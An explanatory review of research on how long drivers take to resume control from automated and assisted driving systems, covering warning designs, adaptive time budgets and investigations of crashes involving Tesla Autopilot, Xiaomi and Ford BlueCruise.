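Drivers do not act at a fixed interval after a hazard appears, so a late response does not necessarily mean that the driver thought there was plenty of time. Muttart, Kuzel and colleagues (2021), in *Factors that Influence Drivers' Responses to Slower-Moving or Stopped Lead Vehicles*, compared ways to predict when drivers respond. Fixed response times failed to predict this in most crash scenarios, while equations based on looming did so with few exceptions.

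Some exceptions to the looming prediction are easy to explain. Drivers responded much earlier than predicted in congested traffic and when a vehicle was sideways across the road, presumably because they could tell that something was wrong without seeing the vehicle expand. At night, they responded later when the tail-lights ahead were closer together than usual, which fits the formula because S is then the distance between the lights. Many drivers also glanced at a mirror just before the expansion became noticeable, and could miss the first sign of danger.

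McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, modelled braking as a build-up of evidence:

dA/dt = kε(t) − M + noise

A is the evidence accumulated so far, and ε(t) is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming the driver expected. The constant k weights that difference, and M raises or lowers the rate at which evidence accumulates. The driver brakes when A reaches 1. This happens sooner in a fast approach than in a slow one, even if the driver sees both immediately.

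The researchers fitted the model to a simulator experiment in which 64 drivers supervised a car following others at 65 mph. The car ahead either braked, hard or gently, or changed lanes to reveal a stalled vehicle 5 or 10 s away. Drivers took over sooner when the scene was more urgent. The model matched their braking times better than a standard distribution of reaction times did. An alert made no significant difference, but the researchers had told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive, so these results are close to a best case.

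Takeover requests show the same pattern. According to meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each extra second of time budget adds 0.2 to 0.3 s to takeover time. Extending the budget from 5 to 10 s would make drivers 1 to 1.5 s slower to take over, but still leave them at least 3.5 s more afterward.

Urgency can shorten people's reaction times only to a limited extent. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1991 simulator study by Lechner and Malaterre in which a car pulled out 2.0 to 2.8 s before the projected collision. Drivers lifted off the accelerator or steered after about 0.8 s, and braked after about 1 s. They first reacted no sooner with 2.0 s to go than with 2.8 s, and 80% of the drivers crashed.

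Drivers may also wait because they do not know what the other vehicle will do. Johnson and colleagues ran their own simulator experiment, in which an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane. Drivers reliably took an escape path when it was fairly certain, but when it was unclear where the oncoming car would go, they were less decisive and usually failed to avoid it. The researchers warn against judging these choices in hindsight, because a swerve that leads into a collision may have looked sensible when the other car could still have stopped or turned back.

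### Countdowns

Designers of automated cars have tried to tell drivers how much time they have. In most experiments, the countdown reaches zero when automated driving ends, some time before any collision.

In *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, Holländer and Pfleging (2018) gave 24 people simulated drives that ended at a motorway exit. Before the takeover request, a screen showed a countdown in seconds, a shrinking bar or nothing. The display had no significant effect on response time, which averaged 2.8 s. Eighteen people preferred the bar, and some said they could follow it from the corner of the eye. Four ignored the countdown, and two felt pressured by it. The paper's statistical test did not support its conclusion that advance notice improved driving. Drivers were also in no danger if they did nothing, because they would only miss the exit.

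In *Bringing the Driver Back In-The-Loop* (Marx, Ebinger and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study with slightly higher stakes, 41 drivers had 15 s of notice before they had to steer around a broken-down vehicle. Each driver saw a countdown to manual driving, a display of how long the automated drive would last, both, or neither. Driving performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Drivers with both displays looked at the road less than the others in the first takeover, but more by the fourth. Practice seems to have helped, but for an owner who rarely gets a takeover request, each one may be more like the first.

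Pipkorn and colleagues tested drivers in a real car on a test track, using a shrinking bar to show the 6 s they had to switch off the automation. The request to take over came either 9 or 18 s before the car would reach a stationary dummy vehicle, so the bar ran out 3 or 12 s before impact. Both groups took about the same time to look up, grip the wheel and switch off the automation, although studies usually find that people take longer when they have more time. The groups may have responded alike because the bar showed both the same 6 s and another car hid the dummy vehicle at first. Nobody crashed, and drivers with the earlier request also braked earlier. But every automated drive used the bar, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

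A display can also show how well the automation is working. Marx and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues in which such a display improved takeovers but also led drivers to spend more time looking away from the road. Looking away is reasonable if the display is right, but it may be wrong, as when the screen of a Patriot air-defence battery showed a friendly jet as a missile.

### Staged warnings

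A staged warning gives people early notice, but it can also teach them to wait, since a first stage implies a second. In *The Sooner the Better*, Epple, Roche and Brandenburg (2018) tested a takeover request with a warning followed by an alarm. Many drivers took over only after the alarm, which led to more crashes. The researchers recommend sounding the alarm earlier.

Staged requests have worked better for planned takeovers. Drivers given up to 60 s of notice before a motorway exit may misjudge how urgent the situation is, according to *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023). In its simulator experiment with 32 people, drivers who received staged requests prepared faster and were less likely to switch back and forth between the road and another activity. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested requests with three stages (information, warning and command), also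 with 32 people, and found that drivers looked at the road and took over sooner than with a single request. The benefit was especially large for drivers who waited until the command, the group that a late alarm puts at risk.

Liang and colleagues find that drivers take over better when the time budget exceeds the time they are likely to need, but worse when it is unnecessarily long.

### Counting down to the right moment

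Suppose the car in the 110 km/h example showed a countdown to impact, starting at 3.9 s when the alert sounds. The average driver would seem to have 1.2 s to spare. But that allows nothing for braking. A countdown to the latest useful action time would start at 1.7 s:

| Moment | Countdown to impact | Countdown to latest useful braking |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sounds | 3.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Last chance to brake and stop | 2.2 s | 0 s |
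| Average driver starts braking | 1.2 s | −1.0 s |

The first countdown is accurate, but it is 2.2 s longer than the time the driver has to decide, so it could mislead even a driver who judges the obstacle correctly.

The second countdown is harder to build because it depends on the road and the manoeuvre. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s², it would start at 0.1 s. If the next lane is clear and the driver can swerve, it would start at about 3 s. The car would have to display one of these times, and showing the swerving time to a driver who then brakes would be dangerous. Reading any number also takes time, and half a second would use almost a third of the 1.7 s.

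A car can instead use the countdown internally. The design in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* calculates the time budget as

time budget = (distance to hazard − safety distance) / speed

If the safety distance is the 67 m needed for braking, this also gives 1.7 s when the alert sounds. The system compares the budget with the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. If the budget is too short, the system escalates the warning and immediately starts its own response, such as braking. In the 110 km/h example, the car would start braking as the alert sounded.

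## How long drivers take to resume control

A car needs an estimate of how long its driver will take to resume control so that it can compare this with the time budget. The 110 km/h example used an average of 2.7 s, but a car designed around that average would give many drivers too little time.

### The average and the slow tail

Drivers took an average of 2.72 s to resume control in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and the 520 values behind the average ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Liang and colleagues quote this average in their 2026 *Human Factors* review of 100 articles on how drivers take back control.

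Each of these 520 values, which the review calls takeover cases, is the average for a group of drivers under one set of conditions, so individual drivers vary more than the values do. The slowest group had little reason to hurry, since its takeover request began a 60-second countdown.

Takeover times are right-skewed, like those of the nuclear crews. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues list in detail, the standard deviation is about 25% to 60% of the mean. Suppose it is 45% of the mean, the mean is 2.72 s and the times follow a lognormal distribution. Then 42% of drivers take longer than the mean, 5% longer than 5.0 s and 1% longer than 6.7 s.

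With a time budget equal to the mean, four drivers in ten would therefore not have touched the controls when time ran out, and most of the others would have almost no time left to brake or steer. In the 110 km/h example, the obstacle is 3.9 s away when the alert sounds. On the same assumptions, about one driver in seven would hit it without braking or steering, unless the urgency made them react faster.

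Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because crash risk depends on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Their averages also leave out people who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are.

They also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what slows people down:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
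|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

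*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays drivers much more than watching a film on a fixed screen, probably because moving their hands back to the wheel takes longer than noticing the request. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time depends partly on how quickly people choose to act, and that cautious older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly. The same explanation fits the first row of the table, since people with more time check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over.

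### Five seconds, seven seconds and twenty-five

Many experiments give drivers a time budget of seven seconds, following a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers travelling at 120 km/h had either 5 or 7 s. According to Liang and colleagues, the drivers took over after an average of 2.10 s with the shorter budget and 2.89 s with the longer one. The average takeover buffer, the time left for the manoeuvre, therefore grew from 2.9 to 4.1 s.

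Pipkorn and colleagues report that, compared with people who had been driving manually, Gold's drivers strayed out of their lane, steered late or accelerated and swerved two to three times as hard after resuming control. Gold and colleagues recommended giving drivers at least seven seconds to resume control, but noted that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that much time. Later experimenters often used seven seconds as a standard.

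Drivers can take much longer when there is no emergency. University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over a simulated car at 70 mph. Stanton argued that designers should cater for this whole range instead of the mean or median. Eriksson added that if a car allows only seven seconds for a routine handover, a stressed driver may swerve or brake harshly and needlessly endanger others.

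Some drivers may have chosen to wait, so the 25.7 s does not show that anyone could not have acted sooner. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, give matching figures for 26 simulator drivers, whom they had told to take over only when they felt it was safe. The figure is therefore more useful for planning a handover before a motorway exit than for predicting how drivers react when a lorry is blocking the lane.

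### Hands on the wheel, first input and steady control

Researchers have defined the end of "takeover time" in several ways. Some measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues measure until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex, which can happen before the driver knows what is ahead, and takes about the same time in different situations.

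The test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, which gave drivers requests 9 or 18 s before a stationary dummy vehicle, separates the steps. A hidden driver in the back seat played the part of the automation for 33 of the participants. Their average times after the request were:

| Step | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the car's display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| At least part of a hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
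| First look at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes settle on the road or obstacle until they reach it | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

On average, the drivers touched the wheel before they looked at the road. Six of the 33 switched off the automation without looking ahead after the request to take over, although a third of all the drivers were already looking ahead when the request came. If a carmaker treated hands on the wheel as proof of control, its cars would hand over to some drivers who had not yet seen the hazard.

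Some of the longest delays had physical causes. Two drivers failed to switch off the automation on their first attempt because they pressed beside the buttons or let go too soon. Another had to take both feet off the seat and put aside the phone and notebook she was using before she could drive.

Drivers take much longer to regain steady control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 s in another. The researchers measured steering corrections, lane position and gaze in the minute after each switch-off.

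Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 s, then many more. Their steering and lane position settled only after 35 to 40 s. They steered more steadily after the regular switch-offs than after those that followed a long look away, perhaps because they expected the regular ones. But the others happened when drivers were inattentive, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of expectation from that of inattention.

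Drivers can brake long before their steering returns to normal, so a car does not have to give 40 s of warning before every obstacle. The Leeds drivers also did not face a hazard immediately after these switch-offs. But the result matters if a second problem follows the first, because a driver who takes over after 3 s and avoids a stopped lorry may still be steering erratically at the next bend.

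*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a paper on how long drivers take to settle after a takeover, describes an earlier study in which some people pressed the brake but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that in some situations the car should stop by itself without asking the driver.

### The Delft experiment

The takeover buffer is the part of the time budget left after the driver's first deliberate input. It has received less attention than takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied it with 57 people in a fixed-base simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h towards a crash blocking its lane. When it was 7 s, or 194 m, away, it beeped three times and displayed a request to take over.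 The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and move back.

While the car drove itself, the participants did a memory task. They watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when its position matched the one from one or two steps earlier. A third, easier version required no memory. The researchers combined the three versions with three levels of traffic (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre), so each person took back control nine times.

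No drivers crashed, and the best results came with takeover buffers of 5 to 6 s, when drivers were most satisfied with their performance and hardly worried about an accident. The minimum time to collision, which is how many seconds drivers were from hitting something at the closest point, did not differ significantly between buffers of 4, 5 and 6 s. Drivers braked increasingly gently as the buffer grew.

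However, the researchers did not assign the buffers. Everyone had a 7 s budget, so a driver with a buffer of 5 to 6 s was one who took over within 1 to 2 s. Quick drivers may have been more skilful or alert, or had an easier scenario, and any of these could also explain why they drove better afterwards. The experiment cannot show that a slow driver would do equally well if the request came earlier. It also cannot show what happens with buffers longer than 7 s, because none were possible.

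After each takeover, participants reported directly how much more or less time they would have liked, using a slider from −10 to +10 s. They generally wanted more than 7 s, even when they had taken over quickly. Since all of them avoided the crash, Liang and colleagues interpret this as a wish for a less stressful takeover.

### A harder task and the same wish for time

Heavier traffic made almost everything worse in the Delft experiment. Drivers came closer to a collision, braked and steered harder, and wanted more time. A harder memory task had a less consistent effect:

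| Measure | p-value for the effect of the memory task |
|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | below .001 |
| Perceived risk | .004 |
| Satisfaction with own performance | .037 |
| Maximum steering angle | .074 |
| Maximum braking | .147 |
| How sufficient the time felt | .168 |

The harder task brought drivers closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how much time they wanted. Distracted drivers may therefore lose safety margin without noticing, which would be a serious problem for any design that lets drivers choose their own time budget.

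The result is too weak to show that the task had a negligible effect on how much time people wanted. A p-value of .168 means that if the task had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 17% of the time. That is too often to count as evidence of an effect, but a small real effect might also produce this result. To show that the effect was negligible, the researchers would have needed to estimate its size and rule out any change large enough to matter, such as half a second.

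The slider registered the effect of traffic, so the memory task probably had a smaller effect than traffic did. But the statistical test could have missed a modest effect of the memory task. Each driver took over under all nine conditions, and the researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the answers as if they came from different people. Some drivers consistently want more time than others, and this test counts those differences as noise. Comparing each driver's answers across conditions would have removed much of that noise.

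The researchers also did not test whether the two effects differed, and finding one significant and the other not does not prove that they did. Drivers rated the harder conditions as riskier and were less satisfied with how they drove in them. They may have blamed their own performance instead of the time they had. The experiment gives designers a reason to be careful about using drivers' preferences to set the time budget, and a good reason to run a larger test.

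### Adaptive time budgets

If drivers differ this much, a fixed budget will be too short for some and longer than necessary for others. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Based on the preferences in the Delft experiment, the suggested buffer is 6.35 s when the predicted takeover time is up to 3 s, and 5.30 s when it is longer. The last column of the table below shows how far ahead a car at 110 km/h would need to detect the problem.

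| Predicted takeover time | Buffer | Time budget | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 6.35 s | 8.35 s | 255 m |
| 2.9 s | 6.35 s | 9.25 s | 283 m |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s | 257 m |
| 5.0 s | 5.30 s | 10.30 s | 315 m |

The rule has an odd jump at 3 s, where a driver predicted to be 0.2 s slower gets a budget 0.85 s shorter. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the preferences, which gives a preferred budget of 0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 s. This line would give the two drivers 8.6 and 8.8 s, which makes more sense because the slower driver gets more time.

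Part of the buffer allows for errors in the predicted takeover time. A car braking from 110 km/h at 7 m/s² has to start 2.2 s before impact, so a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.1 s could take up to 6.2 s and still stop. A driver who had fallen asleep might take longer.

An adaptive budget also requires early information about the problem. In the 110 km/h example, the sensors detect the obstacle at 150 m, less than 5 s away, so the driver cannot have 8 s to respond. The method suits limits that can be identified in advance, such as a motorway exit or roadworks on the car's map. For sudden hazards, Liang and colleagues say the car should issue the request or start evading immediately.

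### How well prediction works

A prediction of takeover time can use the traffic outside, the driver's past behaviour, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and cameras that follow the driver's eyes. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* recommends cameras inside and outside the car and a record of the driver's demographic details. If a model predicted that a driver would need 8 s to take over, the car could point out possible hazards to speed up the response.

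In the text of their review, Liang and colleagues describe signals of where the driver is looking as consistently validated, but in a table they rate the readiness of these signals as "emerging". Wearable heart monitors are at an earlier stage because movement disturbs their readings.

Many models use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used this method to test whether data on a driver's awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity improve predictions of takeover performance over those of a model given only basic facts about the driver. Both did, in different ways. But a car can only infer them from gaze, posture or other signals.

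The statistical model by Zhang and colleagues accounts for urgency, traffic, the type of warning and whether the driver is holding a device. It predicts a takeover time of 2.15 s when the takeover is urgent, the request is audible and the driver is doing a visual task without holding a device. The model leaves so much variation unexplained that only about two-thirds of new experiments under those conditions would have an average between 1.4 and 3.3 s. Predictions for one person on one occasion would be even less certain, unless the car had useful information about that person.

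The Delft researchers' adaptive rule came closer to the drivers' preferences than a fixed 7 s budget did, reducing the average error by 13%. This modest gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers derived the rule from the same drivers and appear to have tested it using takeover times they had already measured, which a car would have to predict. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget.

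Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, propose a formula that calculates the time budget from the driver's response time and experience and the demands of the scenario. In their experiment, a budget of 7 s suited two of the three scenarios. Drivers who also received visual information about the scene took longer to take over, so the researchers add viewing time to the budget.

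### Whether a longer budget is always safer

Liang and colleagues argue in their review that takeover quality follows an inverted U, improving as drivers get more time but worsening once they get more than they need. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, or return to what they were doing because nothing seems to be happening. This is a reason not to give everyone plenty of time instead of predicting how much they need.

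The rising part of the curve has good support. In one experiment in the review, researchers tested budgets from 3 to 60 s and considered 10 s acceptable. Another group tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 s and recommended 15 s. On the test track, drivers who had 9 s swerved with about 1.6 times the sideways acceleration of those who had 18 s.

There is less evidence for the fall. Liang and colleagues drew the curve to summarise the literature and did not fit it to data. Their measure of a good takeover also combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to stay high after the peak. Much of the fall therefore reflects annoyance and wasted time. Preferences also differ. In one study, older people preferred 45 s to 15 s. In another, on two-stage warnings, people liked a 7 s interval between the stages, while a 9 s interval led them to pay more attention to their other task.

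Extra seconds of warning seldom make a single takeover more dangerous, although beyond about 10 s they may not make it much safer. The stronger argument against very long warnings is that drivers may learn to ignore them over months of use. To give 20 s of warning at 110 km/h, a car must act on something more than 600 m away, when it has less evidence about whether the problem is real. It would probably give more unnecessary requests, and drivers who had learned to ignore them might be slow to respond to a real one. Short laboratory experiments cannot measure this long-term effect.

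Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 s to take over, which is also the legal minimum for some automated cars. Under the Delft rule, that would be enough for anyone with a predicted takeover time of 4.7 s or less. Based on the lognormal curve used earlier, about one driver in 15 would need longer.

### Simulators and drivers who know what is coming

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used real cars. People in a simulator cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Response times recorded on the road are shorter. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s, with an overall average of 1.14 s. Eriksson and colleagues cite a similar figure from Google, whose test drivers responded in 0.84 s on average over 272 events. But Google's drivers were professionals testing prototypes, who are supposed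 to watch the road, so their times may not indicate how quickly someone watching a film would respond.

Eriksson and colleagues compared road and simulator takeovers more closely by testing 12 people in a Tesla on British motorways. The median takeover took 3.08 s on the road and 4.56 s in the simulator, and the longest took 15.4 s and 25.75 s. Other differences between the tests may explain some of this gap. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and had a safety driver beside them.

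The researchers still consider simulators a valid tool, partly because times from the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. However, they had sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before pairing them, so both lists were bound to rise together. The high correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, including a long tail, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the road.

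Expecting a request to take over has the opposite effect and makes drivers respond faster. Pipkorn and colleagues told their participants to be ready for a request at any time. In Delft, every request came within a minute of the automation starting, and the Southampton drivers received about a dozen in 20 minutes. People take over about a second faster the second time, so experiments with many repetitions probably make drivers look quicker than they would be in their own cars. Nobody has shown whether this outweighs the effect of feeling safe in a simulator.

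Small experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. None of the 33 drivers in the automated test-track drives crashed, but that result is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9%. The 513 Delft takeovers would lower that limit to about 0.6% if they were independent, but they are not, because each person contributed nine.

Researchers who study the slowest drivers plan for some not to respond in time. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study, the car reclined the seat and told some participants they could sleep. When they had to take over, the car raised the seat and gave them 30 s, with a warning tone every 5 s that became continuous near the end. After 30 s, the car came to a stop.

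## Driver assistance that gives up seconds before a crash

Drivers in the takeover experiments got a request and at least a few seconds to respond, but driver assistance guarantees neither. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching the road already, so the system can switch off at any moment, or drive towards a stopped vehicle without warning. Investigators have found crashes of both kinds.

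### Autopilot at emergency scenes

In August 2021 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after Teslas using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on motorways. On average, Autopilot released control less than 1 s before impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 s before impact.

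With 2.2 s set aside for braking from 110 km/h, a driver who saw the scene 8 s away would have had 5.8 s to respond, about twice the average takeover time. Autopilot disengaged more than a second after the last chance to stop had passed. Tesla's other safety functions were also late. The collision warning came on just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

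NHTSA had data on what the drivers did in eleven of the crashes. None of the eleven took evasive action between 5 and 2 s before impact, although the cars had registered their hands on the wheel. Four had received no reminder to pay attention during the whole stretch of Autopilot use before the crash. As on the test track, hands on the wheel did not show that a driver had seen the hazard.

NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the time for which the hazard was visible in 109 of these crashes. The last column below subtracts 2.2 s for braking, as if every car had been travelling at 110 km/h:

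| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Time available to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 7.8 s or more |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 2.8 to 7.8 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | up to 2.8 s |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | none |

In the 59 crashes in the first two groups, a driver who needed the average 2.7 s to take over could still have stopped from that speed. But in 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

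In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

### Whether systems switch off to avoid blame

If a system releases control just before impact, its maker can truthfully say it was off when the car crashed. Futurism argued that NHTSA's finding cast doubt on crash reports that had seemed to clear Autopilot, including some that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had circulated. Chinese drivers have also accused carmakers of using a late exit to shift blame onto the owner, as 黄 (2026) describes in *碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议*, a report for the business news service Yicai.

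NHTSA did not explain why Autopilot disengaged so late, and it reported no evidence that Tesla intended this. There are several innocent explanations. A driver who looks up and grabs the wheel can disengage Autopilot, and most drivers who reacted at all did so in the last second. In the crashes where emergency braking activated, it may have taken over from Autopilot. Or the system may have detected the hazard only when it was too close to handle, and then passed control to the driver because the design treats the driver as the fallback.

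Li Xiang, chief executive of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, criticises that last design choice. At a launch event quoted by 黄, he said that a sudden exit complies fully with regulations and with functional-safety requirements, the engineering rules for what a system does when it fails. But he said it is the least safe thing the car could do for a human driver, and that nearly half of assisted-driving crashes happen at the moment of takeover.

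American statistics still include a serious crash if the driver-assistance system switches off just before impact. Since mid-2021, carmakers have had to report serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 s of the crash. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), "serious" includes any crash that kills someone, sets off an airbag or sends someone to hospital. However, 12 of the 16 emergency-scene crashes happened before the rule existed, so the rule cannot show what Tesla intended when it designed the earlier software.

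The rule also works only if the carmaker learns of the crash. Tesla's cars send much of their crash data automatically, and Tesla accounts for 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total up to December 2025. Ford had submitted 35. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of another after a month, when the NTSB asked about it. So these totals are a poor measure of whose system is safer.

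Whatever the motive, Autopilot's late release of control probably changed few of the outcomes at emergency scenes, because by then the car could no longer stop in time. The more serious failure was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had slowed the car enough in the seconds before that.

The release itself caused another group of crashes. NHTSA identified 55 cases in which the driver appeared to have turned the wheel far enough to switch off Autopilot's steering without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than 5 s later. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping automatically.

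### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, eastern China, and three university students died. According to Xiaomi's account, reported by Shen for the Chinese news site Jiemian, roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway, and the car was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's assistance system for motorways.

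| Time after the warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | At 116 km/h, the car detects an obstacle, alerts the driver and begins to slow |
| About 1 s | The driver takes over, continues braking and steers |
| 2 to 4 s | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reports that the whole sequence lasted no more than 3 s. The driver took over much faster than the average in experiments, but still too late to avoid the crash.

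Based on the two speeds, the car was roughly 89 m from the barrier when the alert sounded, assuming it slowed steadily over 3 s. Stopping from 116 km/h at 7 m/s² takes 74 m, so the car could have stopped if it had braked that hard immediately instead of starting gently and alerting the driver. A driver who took over one second after the alert and braked equally hard would still have hit the barrier at about 40 km/h. If the sequence lasted only 2 s, the car was about 59 m away and would have hit the barrier at about 52 km/h even if it had braked hard immediately.

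Emergency braking did not help. According to TechNode, the SU7's system could respond to a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h, but not to barriers, guardrails or traffic cones, apparently because doing so could cause false braking. This version of the SU7 had no lidar. According to Xiaomi's data, the driver had been slightly distracted and had taken her hands off the wheel at some point in the eight minutes before the crash. Most of the timeline comes from Xiaomi, which had an obvious interest in it but also gave its data to the police.

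Zhu Xichan, a former professor at Tongji University, has tested such handovers in a simulator. 黄 reports that Zhu's team found an average of 1.7 s between the system's alert and the crash, while drivers needed an average of 2.3 s to recognise the alert and take over effectively. Zhu compared this to asking a sprinter to leave the blocks half a second before the gun. TechNode attributes the same 2.3 s average to NHTSA, so the two figures may have a common origin.

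The difference of 0.6 s leaves out braking. With the 2.2 s needed at 110 km/h included, Zhu's average driver is 2.8 s short.

### Ten metres behind a lorry

In October 2026, 黄 reported a crash near Anshun, on the motorway from Shanghai to Kunming. The driver said that the navigation-assisted system had suddenly quit about 10 m behind a large lorry, at 120 km/h, leaving no time to brake. The car ran into the back of the lorry. The report does not give the lorry's speed, which matters a great deal:

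| | Lorry stationary | Lorry moving at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 120 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Time to impact | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Latest useful braking at 7 m/s² | 2.4 s before impact | 0.8 s before impact |
| Time available to the driver | −2.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Braking needed to avoid contact | 56 m/s² | 6.2 m/s² |

No driver could have responded in either case. But if the lorry was moving, the car could still have narrowly avoided it by braking hard as it handed over control, since a machine, unlike a person, can act within a tenth of a second.

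The problem must also have started earlier, unless the lorry had just pulled into the lane. Chinese law requires drivers travelling above 100 km/h to stay at least 100 m behind the vehicle ahead. At a steady speed, the car would have closed the gap from 100 m to 10 m in 2.7 s if the lorry was stationary, or in 8.1 s if it was moving at 80 km/h. Either the system did not recognise the lorry during that time or it did not slow the car enough. The speed and distance come from the driver's account, and a logged distance of 20 or 30 m would change the calculation.

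Earlier warnings would require sensors with a longer range. Zhu estimates that a car travelling faster than 100 km/h would have to recognise an obstacle 300 to 400 m ahead to give the driver 10 s of notice. An engineer at a carmaker told 黄 that only high-resolution lidar reaches 300 m, and that its range falls to about 150 m in the dark or in very bad weather. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 150 m in 4.5 s.

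Some Chinese commentators have proposed that a system should switch off only after the driver confirms taking over, and should otherwise bring the car to a safe stop. This would not require longer-range sensors, but it would have helped near Anshun only if the car had also braked while waiting for the driver to confirm.

### Two Fords that never slowed down

Early in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, drove into stationary vehicles at full speed, killing three people. The NTSB found that in both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision. BlueCruise did not ask either driver to take over.

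The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. The car was travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in the line of sight for about 12 s. The driver spent 4 of the last 5 s before the crash looking at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times in those 5 s, for no more than 0.4 s each time.

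The NTSB concluded that the driver had enough time to identify the Honda and begin an evasive manoeuvre. That is probably right, but 12 s overstates how long he had. The board considers looming the main cue that the Honda had stopped, and at that speed looming would have become noticeable about 4 s before impact at the earliest. But the Honda's lights were probably on, which would have helped, and another driver who came upon it shortly before managed to change lanes.

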